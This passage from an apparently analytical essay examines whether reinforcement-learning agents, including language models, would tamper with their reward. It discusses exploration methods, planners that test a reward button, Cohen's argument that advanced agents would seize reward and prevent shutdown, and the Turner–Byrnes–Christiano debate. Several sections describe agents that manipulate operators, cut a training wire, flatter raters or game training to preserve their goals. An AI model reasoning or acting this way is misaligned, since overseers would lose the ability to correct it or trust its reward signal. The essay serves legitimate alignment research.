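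Language models usually explore through sampling temperature. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this method along with entropy bonuses and several others. The sampler divides every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax. The bandit policy has a 0.1 percent chance of tampering. A temperature of 2 raises that to 2.4 percent, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about one in 800,000.

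However, a higher temperature can make a long exploit less likely. Suppose an exploit starts with that one unlikely choice and then needs 100 ordinary tokens, each with a 95 percent probability and one alternative. At a temperature of 1, the chance of the whole sequence is about 6 in a million. At a temperature of 2, the unlikely start becomes 24 times as likely, but the probability of each ordinary token falls to 81 percent, and the whole sequence becomes about 200,000 times rarer. High temperatures therefore favour exploits that depend on one unlikely choice over those that need a long coherent sequence.

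A newer method changes the prompt. A rollout with probability p takes 1/p attempts to appear, on average. To make rare rollouts more likely, *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) added short hints, such as the name of a theorem, to some of the prompts while training a model on mathematics. A hint can make a rare approach much more probable, and a further term in the update teaches the model to use that approach without the hint. With 8 rollouts per problem, the model averaged 48.9 percent across five tests, compared with 48.7 percent for ordinary GRPO with 32 rollouts.

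These hints named mathematical ideas and gave the model no reason to tamper. In a coding task, a hint such as "look at how the tests work" could lead the model to tamper by making the first step towards the scoring code more likely. The model would have to work out the remaining steps itself, but the number of steps would matter much less than under random exploration.

### Novelty bonuses and optimism

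Epsilon-greedy exploration gives every action the same random chance. Other schemes favour actions the agent has not tried. The upper confidence bound method, a standard algorithm for bandits, gives each action the score

average reward so far + c × √(ln t / N(a))

where N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken the action and c is a constant, and then picks the action with the highest score. For an untried action N(a) is zero and the score is infinite, so the agent tries every action once before it repeats any. The robot with three choices would press the button by its third episode.

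Optimistic starting values bring untried actions into training on longer tasks. The designer sets every entry in the value table to the highest return the agent could get. An entry falls towards its true value only as the agent tries that action, so untried actions look best. Q-learning passes these high values back to the steps that lead to them. With a discount of 0.99, a prize five steps away keeps 95 percent of its apparent value, so the distance to an untried button has little effect on the robot's choice. If only its position matters, a robot with seven actions in a room of 25 cells has 175 combinations of position and action to test. It can test them in turn, whereas epsilon-greedy exploration would need about 1.7 billion attempts for one five-step route.

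An exploration bonus is an extra reward for something new. A count-based bonus might add 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has made N times before, which gives 1 the first time, 0.71 the second and 0.1 the hundredth. A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent when a learned model predicts the result of its action badly. That model has not been trained on what happens when the robot presses the button, so a press is likely to earn a large bonus.

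The robot must collect this bonus before a policy-gradient method can use it to reinforce the press. But the robot also earns a bonus for each new place along the way. Once it has taken one unusual step towards the table, training makes that step more likely, and the robot can take the next unusual step from there. If each step has a 1 in 70 chance and the robot reliably returns to the farthest point it has reached, a five-step route takes about 350 attempts. Meanwhile, the bonuses for familiar places shrink, so the robot earns less and less by staying near the trash.

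A planning agent, or one with optimistic values, can assign the bonus to pressing the button in advance, so it does not need these bonuses along the way. It then seeks out the button because it has never pressed it, even if it has no evidence that doing so changes the reward.

Novelty bonuses can also keep an agent away from what it does not know. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark, or play with the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Inspecting is the better exploration because an agent that inspects can still calculate everything the display would have taught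 it.

Viteri and colleagues proved that several common bonuses favour the display. Every policy that maximises their count-based bonus over any scoring period of 64 steps or more skips the inspection. So does every policy that maximises either of two bonuses for hard-to-predict observations, at any discount rate. The random display keeps producing unpredictable results, although the agent has nothing left to learn from it. A television showing random noise can hold an agent's attention for the same reason.

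Bonuses for gaining information do better when there are finitely many ways the world might be and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability. The undiscounted total of its information gain then always rewards a strict improvement in exploration. These results concern policies that maximise each bonus exactly, not whether training would find those policies. They suggest that if a robot that does not know what the button does earns a bonus for prediction error, a screen of random noise could distract it from the button. A bonus for information would favour testing the button if pressing it reveals something the robot cannot learn more easily elsewhere.

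### Traps

Theorems about agents that try every action usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Many results require an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. Leike warns that in other environments exploration can lead into traps, situations the agent can never leave. His own result that one method's total losses grow more slowly than time also assumes that the agent can recover.

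Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption and considered agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. In the strong form, the agent's expected future reward must approach the best it could still achieve from where it is, so an agent in a trap need only do as well as the trap allows. They proved that, for any given event, such an agent will eventually either cause it or become unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, exploration will eventually either destroy the agent or leave it unable to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation.

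The proof starts with a hypothetical agent that tries some plan only finitely many times, although the opportunity keeps arising. Some possible world matches everything this agent has seen, but one more attempt there would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt is not optimal in that world, so an agent that is optimal in every world must keep trying the plan. If each attempt has at least some fixed positive chance of causing an event, the chance that the event never happens goes to zero as the attempts continue.

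The event could also be a press of the button. By the theorem, the robot will eventually press it unless the button becomes permanently unreachable. The proof assumes that no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever. Successful tampering might violate that assumption, but an asymptotically optimal agent would then have to obtain nearly that much reward anyway, by tampering or by some other means. The theorem does not give a time by which a particular robot will press the button.

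An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a choice between an action that always earns 0.5 and another that earns 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 after that. The agent starts with a 50 percent belief that the time will never come. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so an agent that maximises expected reward stops exploring. Whether such an agent would avoid pressing a button depends on its initial beliefs about buttons.

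An agent can also explore by letting a mentor choose its actions. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. If the mentor never presses the button, exploration will not lead to a press, although Mentee could still press it because its model of the world predicts a reward.

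Some other safe-exploration methods let the agent explore only in simulation, or only take actions from which it can probably return. Requiring a way to return would not stop the robot from pressing its button, because it can drive back to the trash afterwards. Resetting the room after each episode would not solve the problem either, because it undoes physical damage but not the change in the policy's weights. With a large step size, a single rewarded press can make tampering the robot's usual behaviour. Designers who want the agent to explore widely therefore need to keep the button out of reach or, before each update, discard any episode that contains a press.

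### Short and long routes

The formulas rank the schemes differently for short and long routes. The table starts with the schemes that weaken the protection most, assuming the settings above and an agent that does not already tend towards the button.

| Rank | One step from the button | Five steps from the button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optimism and planned novelty-seeking: the agent tries the button almost at once | Optimism and planned novelty-seeking: the agent goes there on purpose |
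| 2 | Epsilon-greedy: 1 in 70 per step | Novelty bonuses with policy gradients: the agent advances one new step at a time, unless noise distracts it |
| 3 | Entropy bonuses and temperature: the chance depends heavily on the setting | Entropy bonuses: the chance depends on the reward given up and on how many other detours there are |
| 4 | Novelty bonuses with policy gradients: no direct pull until the first press | Epsilon-greedy and high temperature: the chance falls exponentially with the number of unlikely steps |

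Epsilon-greedy exploration drops from second place to last because it needs all five unlikely steps in a row. Novelty bonuses move up because the agent can learn the route in pieces. A hint in the prompt has no fixed place in this order because one that points towards the scoring process could make even a long route likely, while one about the intended task might make it rarer.

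## Agents that predict the reward of an action before trying it

A planning agent can find the button by calculation, without first having to act as the exploration schemes above do. A reward that has played no part in its training can therefore still lead it to act.

### How a planner scores a plan

Suppose the cleaning robot has two learned components. A world model takes the current situation and a proposed action and predicts what happens next. A reward model takes the predicted situation and predicts the reward. The robot runs a plan through the world model one step at a time, adds up the predicted rewards, and does the same for other plans. It then carries out the plan with the highest total. Everitt and colleagues write the standard reinforcement learning agent in this form. For every possible policy π it computes

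V(π) = expected sum of predicted rewards until the end of the episode, if the agent follows π

and acts on the policy with the highest V.

A robot with seven actions has 16,807 possible five-step plans, and it can score all of them without moving.

Both models learn from recorded episodes, so if no episode contains a button press, neither has been trained on the real reward for pressing. But the reward model still predicts a reward for situations missing from its data, and its prediction for a press depends on how it generalises. If it predicts 100 for pressing and 1 for honest work, the robot presses the button, whether or not the 100 is right. When the robot picks the highest-scoring of thousands of plans, it also often picks one whose reward the model overestimates. These errors tend to be largest where the model has no data.

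### Two explanations of the same rewards

Suppose the person has pressed the button every time trash went into the can, and at no other time. The trash hypothesis is that reward comes when the trash is put away, and the button hypothesis is that it comes when the button registers a press. Both predict every recorded reward correctly because the two events always happened together. Their predictions differ for a press without any trash.

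Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the robot has seen the data:

P(button | data) / P(trash | data) = P(button) / P(trash) × P(data | button) / P(data | trash)

The last ratio is 1, so ten thousand such episodes leave the odds unchanged. The record is consistent with a planner that predicts a high reward for pressing.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses two rewards to describe the ambiguity. A principal, such as the person with the button, judges the situation and assigns an inner reward. The agent receives only an observed reward, which is the inner reward transformed by a "self-delusion function" that depends on what the agent has done to its sensors. The two rewards are equal until the agent interferes.

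An accident can give the robot evidence about which hypothesis is true before it does anything. Suppose the person leans on the button by mistake and the robot receives a reward with no trash in the can. The button hypothesis predicts this reward with certainty. If such an error happens only once in a thousand presses under the trash hypothesis, the accident multiplies the odds in favour of the button hypothesis by a thousand.

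### When a first attempt pays

Suppose honest work earns 1 per step. The robot can press the button a hundred times in a step, so a step at the button earns 100 if the button hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. If the robot gives the hypothesis a probability of p, a step at the button has an expected reward of 100p, which is higher than that of honest work when p is above 1 percent.

This treats the step as the robot's last. With N steps left, one step at the button also reveals which hypothesis is true. If the 100 arrives, the robot can go on pressing. If nothing arrives, it returns to work and has lost 1. Testing has an expected total of p × 100N + (1 − p) × (N − 1), compared with N for working throughout, so it pays when

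p > 1 / (99N + 1)

With one step left, the threshold is 1 percent. With 1,000 steps left, it is about one in 99,000.

If the test succeeds, the planner has evidence against the trash hypothesis and will press the button on every remaining step. If the robot also uses on-policy training, the press is now a sampled action with an advantage of about 99, so the update strengthens it. The policy is then no longer protected from the button's reward, although it remains true that rewards the robot never samples cannot affect the update. If the test fails, the planner drops the button hypothesis and the update discourages pressing.

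If the person instead switches the robot off after any press, a press brings a reward of at most 100, while 1,000 steps of work bring 1,000. The robot therefore keeps working even if it is certain that the button hypothesis is true. Some researchers argue that an agent with foresight would decline to tamper for another reason, which is that the reward would change its goals.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has a rule for setting p, which the example leaves open. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and halves an environment's initial weight for each extra bit its program needs. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to a scientist who starts with no knowledge of the environment and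 builds a model by interacting with it.

If the button hypothesis takes k more bits to write down than the trash hypothesis, the odds against it under this rule are 2ᵏ to 1. In the example, a robot with one step left would test the button only if k were at most 6, and a robot with 1,000 steps left would test it only if k were at most 16. The extra 999 steps make up for only ten more bits, so tampering depends heavily on how complicated the button hypothesis is relative to the rest of what the agent has to model.

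In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue that AIXI would eventually seize control of its reward. One of its hypotheses is "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". They expect this hypothesis to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true. If some course of action would then let AIXI take over the world and keep its reward at the maximum, AIXI would find and follow it.

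The argument assumes that AIXI has the true hypothesis available, computes the best plan exactly and values reward far into the future. No real computer could do the necessary calculations. The argument also needs some evidence that separates the key from the task, such as an operator's mistake or a test by AIXI itself.

The same paper describes BoMAI, an agent that maximises reward only for the current episode instead of over a long horizon. It runs in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. By the time BoMAI could affect anything outside, it has already received all of that episode's reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove, under a formal assumption for which they offer some empirical support, that BoMAI eventually learns that intervening outside cannot raise its reward. It still learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, because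 it can learn from all past episodes even though it values reward only in the current one.

The design limits how far tampering can reach, but BoMAI still has an incentive to tamper inside the room. It could gain by manipulating the operator, and a robot in its place could gain by pressing a button on the operator's desk.

### Scoring plans with the current reward function

Designers can also change what the planner adds up. Everitt and colleagues analyse such changes with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to connect an agent's decisions to the events they affect and the rewards that follow. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. The agent can have this goal only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from a decision through the event to a reward. Such a path does not guarantee the goal, because an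 arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

For a standard planner, one path runs from today's action, through the reward function that will be running tomorrow, to tomorrow's reward. A planner can therefore gain by changing the function. To block this path, the planner can predict future situations as before but score them all with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this design, current-RF optimization, to Jürgen Schmidhuber. If R is the reward, S(t) the situation at step t and θ(t) the settings of the reward function at that step, the two planners add up

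standard planner: R(S(t); θ(t)) over all future steps t

current-RF planner: R(S(t); θ(now)) over all future steps t

Suppose a program on the robot counts the pieces of trash in the can, and the robot could rewrite the program to give a reward of 100 per step. A standard planner predicts that reward and rewrites the program. A current-RF planner applies the current program to the predicted room, finds no new trash in the can, scores the plan at 0 and keeps cleaning.

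Everitt and colleagues illustrate the designs with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user to have this corrected, or step on special tiles to change the rewards itself. A standard planner does best by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and then collecting both.

If a current-RF planner takes into account that a corrected reward function will guide its later actions, it avoids the user, protects the mistaken function and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its present function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Designers who want to be able to correct an agent would therefore choose the version that ignores future changes, even though it does not protect its reward function from accidents.

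The result needs two assumptions for the version that ignores changes. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. Second, the function must score the state of the world rather than its own future settings. For the version that anticipates changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world will develop.

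The design is harder to apply to the robot with the button, because a person supplies the reward and there is no program that can score imagined rooms. The designers would need a learned reward model, and if that model has learned the button hypothesis, it already gives pressing the button a high score. Scoring plans with the current reward function removes the incentive to change the function, but it cannot fix a function that rewards the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

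A planner can also exploit a reward function without changing it, by giving it false input. If the counting program relies on a camera, the robot could tape a picture of a full can over the lens, and the current program would give that plan a high score. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's remedy of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. The robot's world model would still represent the real can as empty. This works only if those beliefs accurately represent what matters for the task and the reward function interprets them correctly.

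### The argument about advanced agents

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) applies the two-hypothesis problem to advanced agents that learn their goal from observations. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can suppose that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads, and it can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The number on the box is always accurate, so the problem does not come from a badly specified reward.

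Cohen lists six assumptions, and the interview also covers cases where most of them could fail:

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its goal at least as well as a person | A policy that does one narrow task without working out what the task is |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | An agent designed to be pessimistic |
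| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the intended hypothesis | A chess program, for which "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | An agent that values only its next few rewards |
| Some available actions would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent in a sealed room |
| It can beat less capable opponents at any game it is possible to win | An agent only slightly more capable than people |

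The assumptions about hypotheses, planning, bias and tests that sacrifice little reward are enough to conclude that the agent would tamper a first time. The two about control lead to the much stronger conclusion that people could not stop it. Cohen reasons that people would switch off an agent that tampered openly, so tampering increases its long-run reward only if it can prevent this. The robot's calculation about being switched off is the same on a smaller scale. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

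One reply is that the designers could show the agent during training that the camera is not what matters, by holding up false numbers and pressing a second button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen answers that the agent can still suppose that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the second button. This fits the new data just as well, but it is a little more complicated, so enough such exceptions might make the tampering hypothesis too unlikely for the agent to test. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would like to see people investigate this.

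Another reply rejects the assumption that the agent pursues reward. The interviewers asked Cohen about Turner's argument that reward selects among policies and need not be a policy's goal. Cohen replied that an agent playing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with that observation. He also doubted that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. His argument is persuasive for agents that keep learning their goal from feedback while they work, but much less so for a policy that receives no reward signal after training and applies fixed habits to a familiar task. Cohen accepts that such a policy is enough for some narrow tasks, but expects it to be of limited use elsewhere.

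The disagreement also affects whether reward tampering counts as a mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that looked correct in training but proves wrong later. Cohen uses "goal misgeneralisation" for an agent that fails to consider the true source of its reward. On his account, the agent that tests the camera is generalising well, so better reasoning would make tampering more likely.

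Pessimism removes the agent's incentive to test. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) formally defines an agent that judges each plan by the worst prediction among the hypotheses it still finds plausible. The worst case for pressing is 0, and honest work earns 1 under either hypothesis, so a robot of this kind works even if p is 50 percent. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent trained with a mentor's help will probably avoid causing any given new event that the mentor would never cause. If accidental presses rule out the trash hypothesis, the robot stays cautious only if it still finds some other hypothesis plausible under which pressing goes badly.

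Designers can also penalise an agent for departing from a policy that imitates a trusted person, much like the penalty in GRPO. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) argues that this gives limited protection in new situations. An imitator with little data about a situation must assign some probability to acts the person would never take, and reward maximisation can then amplify that probability.

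Under a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each action's original probability by exp(predicted reward/β) and rescales the results. Suppose the imitator makes a press one-millionth as likely as work, and the predicted rewards are 100 for a press and 1 for work. The agent is then more likely to press than to work unless β is above about 7.2. A penalty heavy enough to prevent this tampering also keeps the agent from learning much from honest reward. If the predicted reward for idling is 0, the agent's odds of working rather than idling are only 15 percent higher than the imitator's.

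### Planners that emerge in training, and imagined episodes

Ordinary policy-gradient training may also produce agents that plan. *General agents need world models* gives algorithms that extract accurate world models from general agents, even from agents much less competent than its proof assumes. To seek reward, an agent with a world model must also predict reward and choose actions based on its predictions.

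A simple bandit shows how training can favour agents that predict reward. Suppose the action that gives reward changes from time to time, and the network receives its own past rewards as input. REINFORCE can train it to switch actions after a few rewards of zero, and it will keep doing so after its weights are frozen. A network without that input keeps choosing the old action until further training changes its weights. Each weight update still uses only sampled rewards, but the network that has learned to switch responds to evidence about which action gives reward.

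Some agents also use their world model for training. The policy acts inside the world model, the reward model scores these imagined episodes, and the algorithm updates the policy from them. The update claim then applies to what the policy samples in imagination, including actions the robot has never taken. If the policy presses the button in 0.1 percent of episodes, a million imagined episodes will include about a thousand presses at first. If the reward model gives each press 100, the policy can learn to press before the robot has ever touched the real button, whereas a reward of 0 makes pressing rarer.

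## Whether an agent with foresight would avoid trying to tamper

A planner that adds up predicted reward will press the button once it thinks a press is likely enough to be rewarded. But a robot with foresight could also predict that training would change it after a press. If it chose plans by how much trash they clear, and expected a rewarded press to turn it into a robot that mostly presses buttons, it would have a reason to avoid the button. Turner argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Two other alignment researchers debated the argument in the discussion below the essay, where Steven Byrnes mostly supported it and Paul Christiano mostly opposed it.

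### Turner's two arguments

Turner first asks whether anything forces an agent to tamper. Value iteration, a textbook method that guarantees the best policy, starts with a complete list of situations and their rewards. It repeatedly recalculates the value of every situation from the values of its neighbours, so a large reward raises the value of situations farther away with each pass.

His example is a drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1,000 after a journey of 100 steps, while staying at home gives 1 per step. With a discount of 0.99, staying at home forever is worth 100, and the drug is worth 366 from the front door. After about 100 passes, value iteration sends the agent abroad for a drug it has never tried. It can do so because its list already includes the drug's reward, just as the exact gradient includes the button's. A real learner has no such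 list. The argument then runs:

1. Reinforcement learning forces an agent to tamper only if it guarantees the best policy.
2. For an agent that learns from its own attempts, the guarantee requires trying everything.
3. An agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself, so capable agents will not explore that way.
4. Therefore reinforcement learning does not force a real agent to tamper.

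This answers anyone who thinks that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. It doesn't show that tampering is unlikely, because an agent can skip almost every possible action and still try this one. Turner's second argument is about what an agent would choose:

1. Past rewards came when the robot put trash away, so they strengthened the parts of its network that notice and handle trash. It now chooses plans by how much trash they put away.
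2. It understands that a press brings reward, and that the reward would make it press more often.
3. It predicts that a robot that mostly presses the button puts away less trash.
4. So by the standard it uses now, pressing is a bad plan, and it does not press.

Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals an agent might acquire, since a future self that has lost a goal will usually do a poor job of achieving it. He suggests this is why most people don't try to stimulate their own reward systems directly.

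The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for high reward. This is a reply to the common objection that, because training selects for high reward, it should produce agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The planner's odds between the trash and button hypotheses stayed unchanged for the same reason.

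The second premise depends on timing. A robot that knocks the button by accident in its first week gets the reward before it can predict what the reward will do. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can make that prediction.

In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to it, remarks that the agent would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change its goals. A robot that refuses to press the button in order to protect its goals could cut the wire for the same reason. That would not raise its reward, so it is not reward tampering as defined here, but the person could no longer train the robot.

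### Choosing what not to explore

Byrnes preferred a weaker conclusion than Turner's, namely that such an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. He had in mind the design described in his *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, in which programmers write in a world model and a value function as separate parts. The value function is a learned estimate of how good a situation is. He notes that an agent without those parts may or may not develop planning, and if it does, the planning's goal may or may not match the reward.

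Byrnes pointed out that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head and taking cocaine many times. Designers would presumably want an agent that can foresee what the anvil would do and decline to try it. The same ability would let the agent foresee addiction and decline the cocaine. An agent that controls its exploration in this way can avoid every situation in which the reward doesn't match the task, so it may never learn to prefer the reward.

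In a related discussion, Byrnes explained why knowing about a reward need not create a desire for it. An agent judges the plan to take a drug using the value function it has before taking it. Understanding exactly how the drug works doesn't get anyone hooked, because only experience of the drug, starting with the first dose, changes that function and makes the agent want another.

Turner gave an example of an agent deliberately avoiding a reward. An agent trained with rewards of 1 to collect raspberries faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. It predicts that collecting the blueberry would train it to go after blueberries, and that it would then collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze.

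One commenter found this agent implausible. He argued that if it can predict how the blueberry's reward would change it, it can also predict the reward itself, and a sensible planner would seek that reward. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would do so. Another commenter replied that a learned value function can steer a planner away from the predicted reward. The first answered that EfficientZero's predictions also train its value function, so a high predicted reward would soon make the maze look attractive. Neither commenter tested this. Turner said he had only meant to show that avoidance was possible, and that he wasn't sure when an agent would bypass its own planning process in this way.

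The two sides were describing different agents. A planner that decides by predicted reward collects the blueberry, while one that decides by values it formed from collecting raspberries can leave the blueberry alone. Many agents would probably be somewhere in between, and Turner himself expects capable ones to place some weaker value on reward.

A robot that values reward only slightly may still press the button if doing so yields enough reward. Suppose the robot values a piece of trash cleared at 1 and a unit of reward at w. Over its last 1,000 steps, it can clear 1,000 pieces and earn 1,000 units of reward, for a total value of 1,000 + 1,000w. If it presses the button instead, it earns 100 units per step, for a total value of 100,000w. It will press if w is above 1/99, or about 1 percent. So a robot that valued a piece of trash 90 times as much as a unit of reward would still press, unless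 it valued additional reward less as the total grew.

The evidence from people is similarly mixed, since most avoid cocaine but some don't. A commenter on Turner's later post thought many people would try direct stimulation if it worked reliably, and suspected that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime. If that is right, people's restraint is weak evidence of how an agent would treat a button with no side effects.

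### Small errors that training samples every day

Christiano doubted that unexplored actions mattered much. He argued that reward and task differ even when the agent behaves as intended, because almost no reward signal is perfect. A capable policy that picks whatever it expects to be rewarded will score slightly better in ordinary episodes than one that tries to do the task, and training strengthens whatever scores better. He concluded that incomplete exploration can explain why an agent learns "task completion" instead of "reward" only if the two agree almost perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

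Suppose human raters score a language model's answers. A plain answer gets 0.70, and the same answer with a compliment to the questioner gets 0.72, although the compliment helps no one. The model initially adds a compliment 30 percent of the time. Under REINFORCE with a step size of 0.1, that share rises to an average of about 90 percent after 4,200 episodes and to more than 99 percent after 51,200, the length of Zhang and colleagues' run.

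GRPO removes the scale of rewards, so among otherwise equal answers it would treat a bonus of 0.02 for compliments like a bonus of 2. In practice the answers would also differ in quality, which would make the effect less clear.

Avoiding an unexplored maze would not have prevented this, because the over-rewarded answers were in the first batch. By the time the model could predict how training would change it, it might already favour compliments and have no reason to avoid the reward for them.

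Byrnes's main reply was that if reward and task agree closely early in training, an agent may come to want the task, the reward, or both. He thought it hard to predict which. If it comes to want the task and then becomes capable enough to control its own situation, it can avoid the cases where reward and task differ. A commenter answered that this works if the two agree everywhere except in rare cases, such as seizing control of the reward, but much less well if the agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

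Byrnes conceded the point, other things being equal, but said they often aren't. Regularisation, meaning any training pressure that favours some policies regardless of their reward, could outweigh a small difference in score. One example is the penalty for departing from a reference model. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy raises the share of compliments from 30 percent to only 34 percent, compared with 76 percent at a weight of 0.01. As with tampering, a penalty strong enough to suppress the compliments also suppresses honest improvements of the same size.

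Christiano's argument is convincing about compliments, but a habit of flattery falls short of a desire for reward. A model that simply adds compliments earns the same score as one that predicts what the rater will like and supplies it, as long as raters give too much credit only for compliments. If raters also give too much credit for length in essays and a confident tone in medical answers, the second model gains from all three, while the first has to learn new habits for length and tone.

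*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a simple mathematical model. It divides rollouts into those that reason about reward and those that follow local habits instead, and each kind has a success rate that improves with practice. In a single training environment, reasoning about reward wins if it starts with a higher success rate and local habits don't catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster than they do. With many environments, practice in one also helps in the others.

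More varied training favours reasoning about reward if that reasoning generalises at least as well as the local habits do and gives better results on average. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail, and in the simulations this relationship is close to a power law. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments on small language models to test them.

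A model that reasons about reward in this sense may never tamper. A commenter on the post distinguished foresight from treating the reward process as something the agent can change, two properties that people often conflate. A model with foresight that takes its raters as fixed would flatter them skilfully and leave the scoring program alone. So Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect specification gaming, and it weakens Turner's premise that the agent ends up caring about the task. But expecting the agent to press the button requires the further assumption that it sees the reward process as changeable.

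### Whether to seek or refuse the reward

An agent that wants to keep its goals might also take the reward to protect them. A commenter pointed out that an older argument about deceptive AI predicts this. According to that argument, the agent that likes raspberries should collect the blueberry because training will leave it unchanged if it scores highly.

Byrnes traced the difference to how training updates the agent. In the older argument, training updates the agent once at the end of each episode, which he compared to evolution. An animal whose genes make it like raspberries best promotes raspberry-eating by having many descendants with the same genes, even if that means spending its time on other things. In his own argument, training continually updates a value function, which resembles learning within one lifetime. Each reward then changes what the agent likes, so an agent that wants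 to keep liking raspberries should avoid anything that would give it a stronger taste for something else.

Another commenter argued more generally that a policy should earn as much reward as it can if training selects whole policies, but that an agent should accept reward only for doing what it values if training selects parts of policies. He half-seriously suggested mixing the two kinds of update. If designers labelled each episode with the kind it used, an agent that scored higher in the whole-policy episodes would reveal that it was reasoning about its training. Without labels, the agent could not fully protect its goals in either kind of episode.

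Policy-gradient training does not quite match either case. It often updates only at the end of an episode, as in the evolutionary case, but it changes the weights of a single policy. Suppose a language model writes that it will collect the blueberry so that training leaves its preference for raspberries alone, and then collects it. The update strengthens both the reasoning and the act. But rollouts that collect the blueberry without that reasoning earn the same reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve the preference for raspberries, and collecting the blueberry may not protect it for long.

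Refusing the blueberry is fragile too, because GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. If one rollout takes the blueberry, the others get negative advantages, as honest work did in a group with one tampering episode. The update then makes the reasoning that led them to abstain less likely.

Turner wrote that an agent could reduce its probability of exploring the maze to zero, but a softmax policy can only make it small. Suppose the model reasons its way to refusing in 99.9 percent of rollouts and takes the blueberry in a tenth of the rest. It then takes the blueberry in one rollout in 10,000, so this is almost certain to happen at least once in a run of 51,200 rollouts.

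In a LessWrong post, Anders considers a more recent version of the question, about agents that want reward. Some would want it only in the current episode, while others would also want it in later ones. Anders considers the first kind most likely because reinforcement learning favours it, especially when agents train together or keep training during use. The second kind could survive by behaving in training so that updates don't change its goals, which Anders thinks is moderately likely. Both kinds would generally take a reward available in training, so neither gives the protection that Turner described.

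### What Turner later withdrew

In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. He does so in a December 2025 post and withdraws one of his earlier arguments. He had argued that an agent could make reward its main goal only if thoughts about getting reward occurred early enough for training to strengthen them, and that they would not, because agents don't know about reward early in training. But a language model has already read about reward in its pretraining text, so it can produce such thoughts from the first rollout.

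How quickly training reinforces thoughts about the grader depends heavily on how often the agent already has them. Suppose such thoughts raise a score by 0.02, the same advantage the compliments had. With a step size of 0.1, REINFORCE takes about 27,000 episodes to bring them from 1 percent of rollouts to half. If they start in one rollout in a million, it takes about 250 million episodes.

But a model can also gain foresight by reading about reward. If it knows what graders are, it may know what updates do too, and could start avoiding certain rewards much earlier than the robot could. Turner's correction therefore makes both reward-seeking and deliberate avoidance possible sooner.

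He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the early thoughts, he mentions the risk that models learn from their training data that smart AIs pursue reward, and then do the same. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

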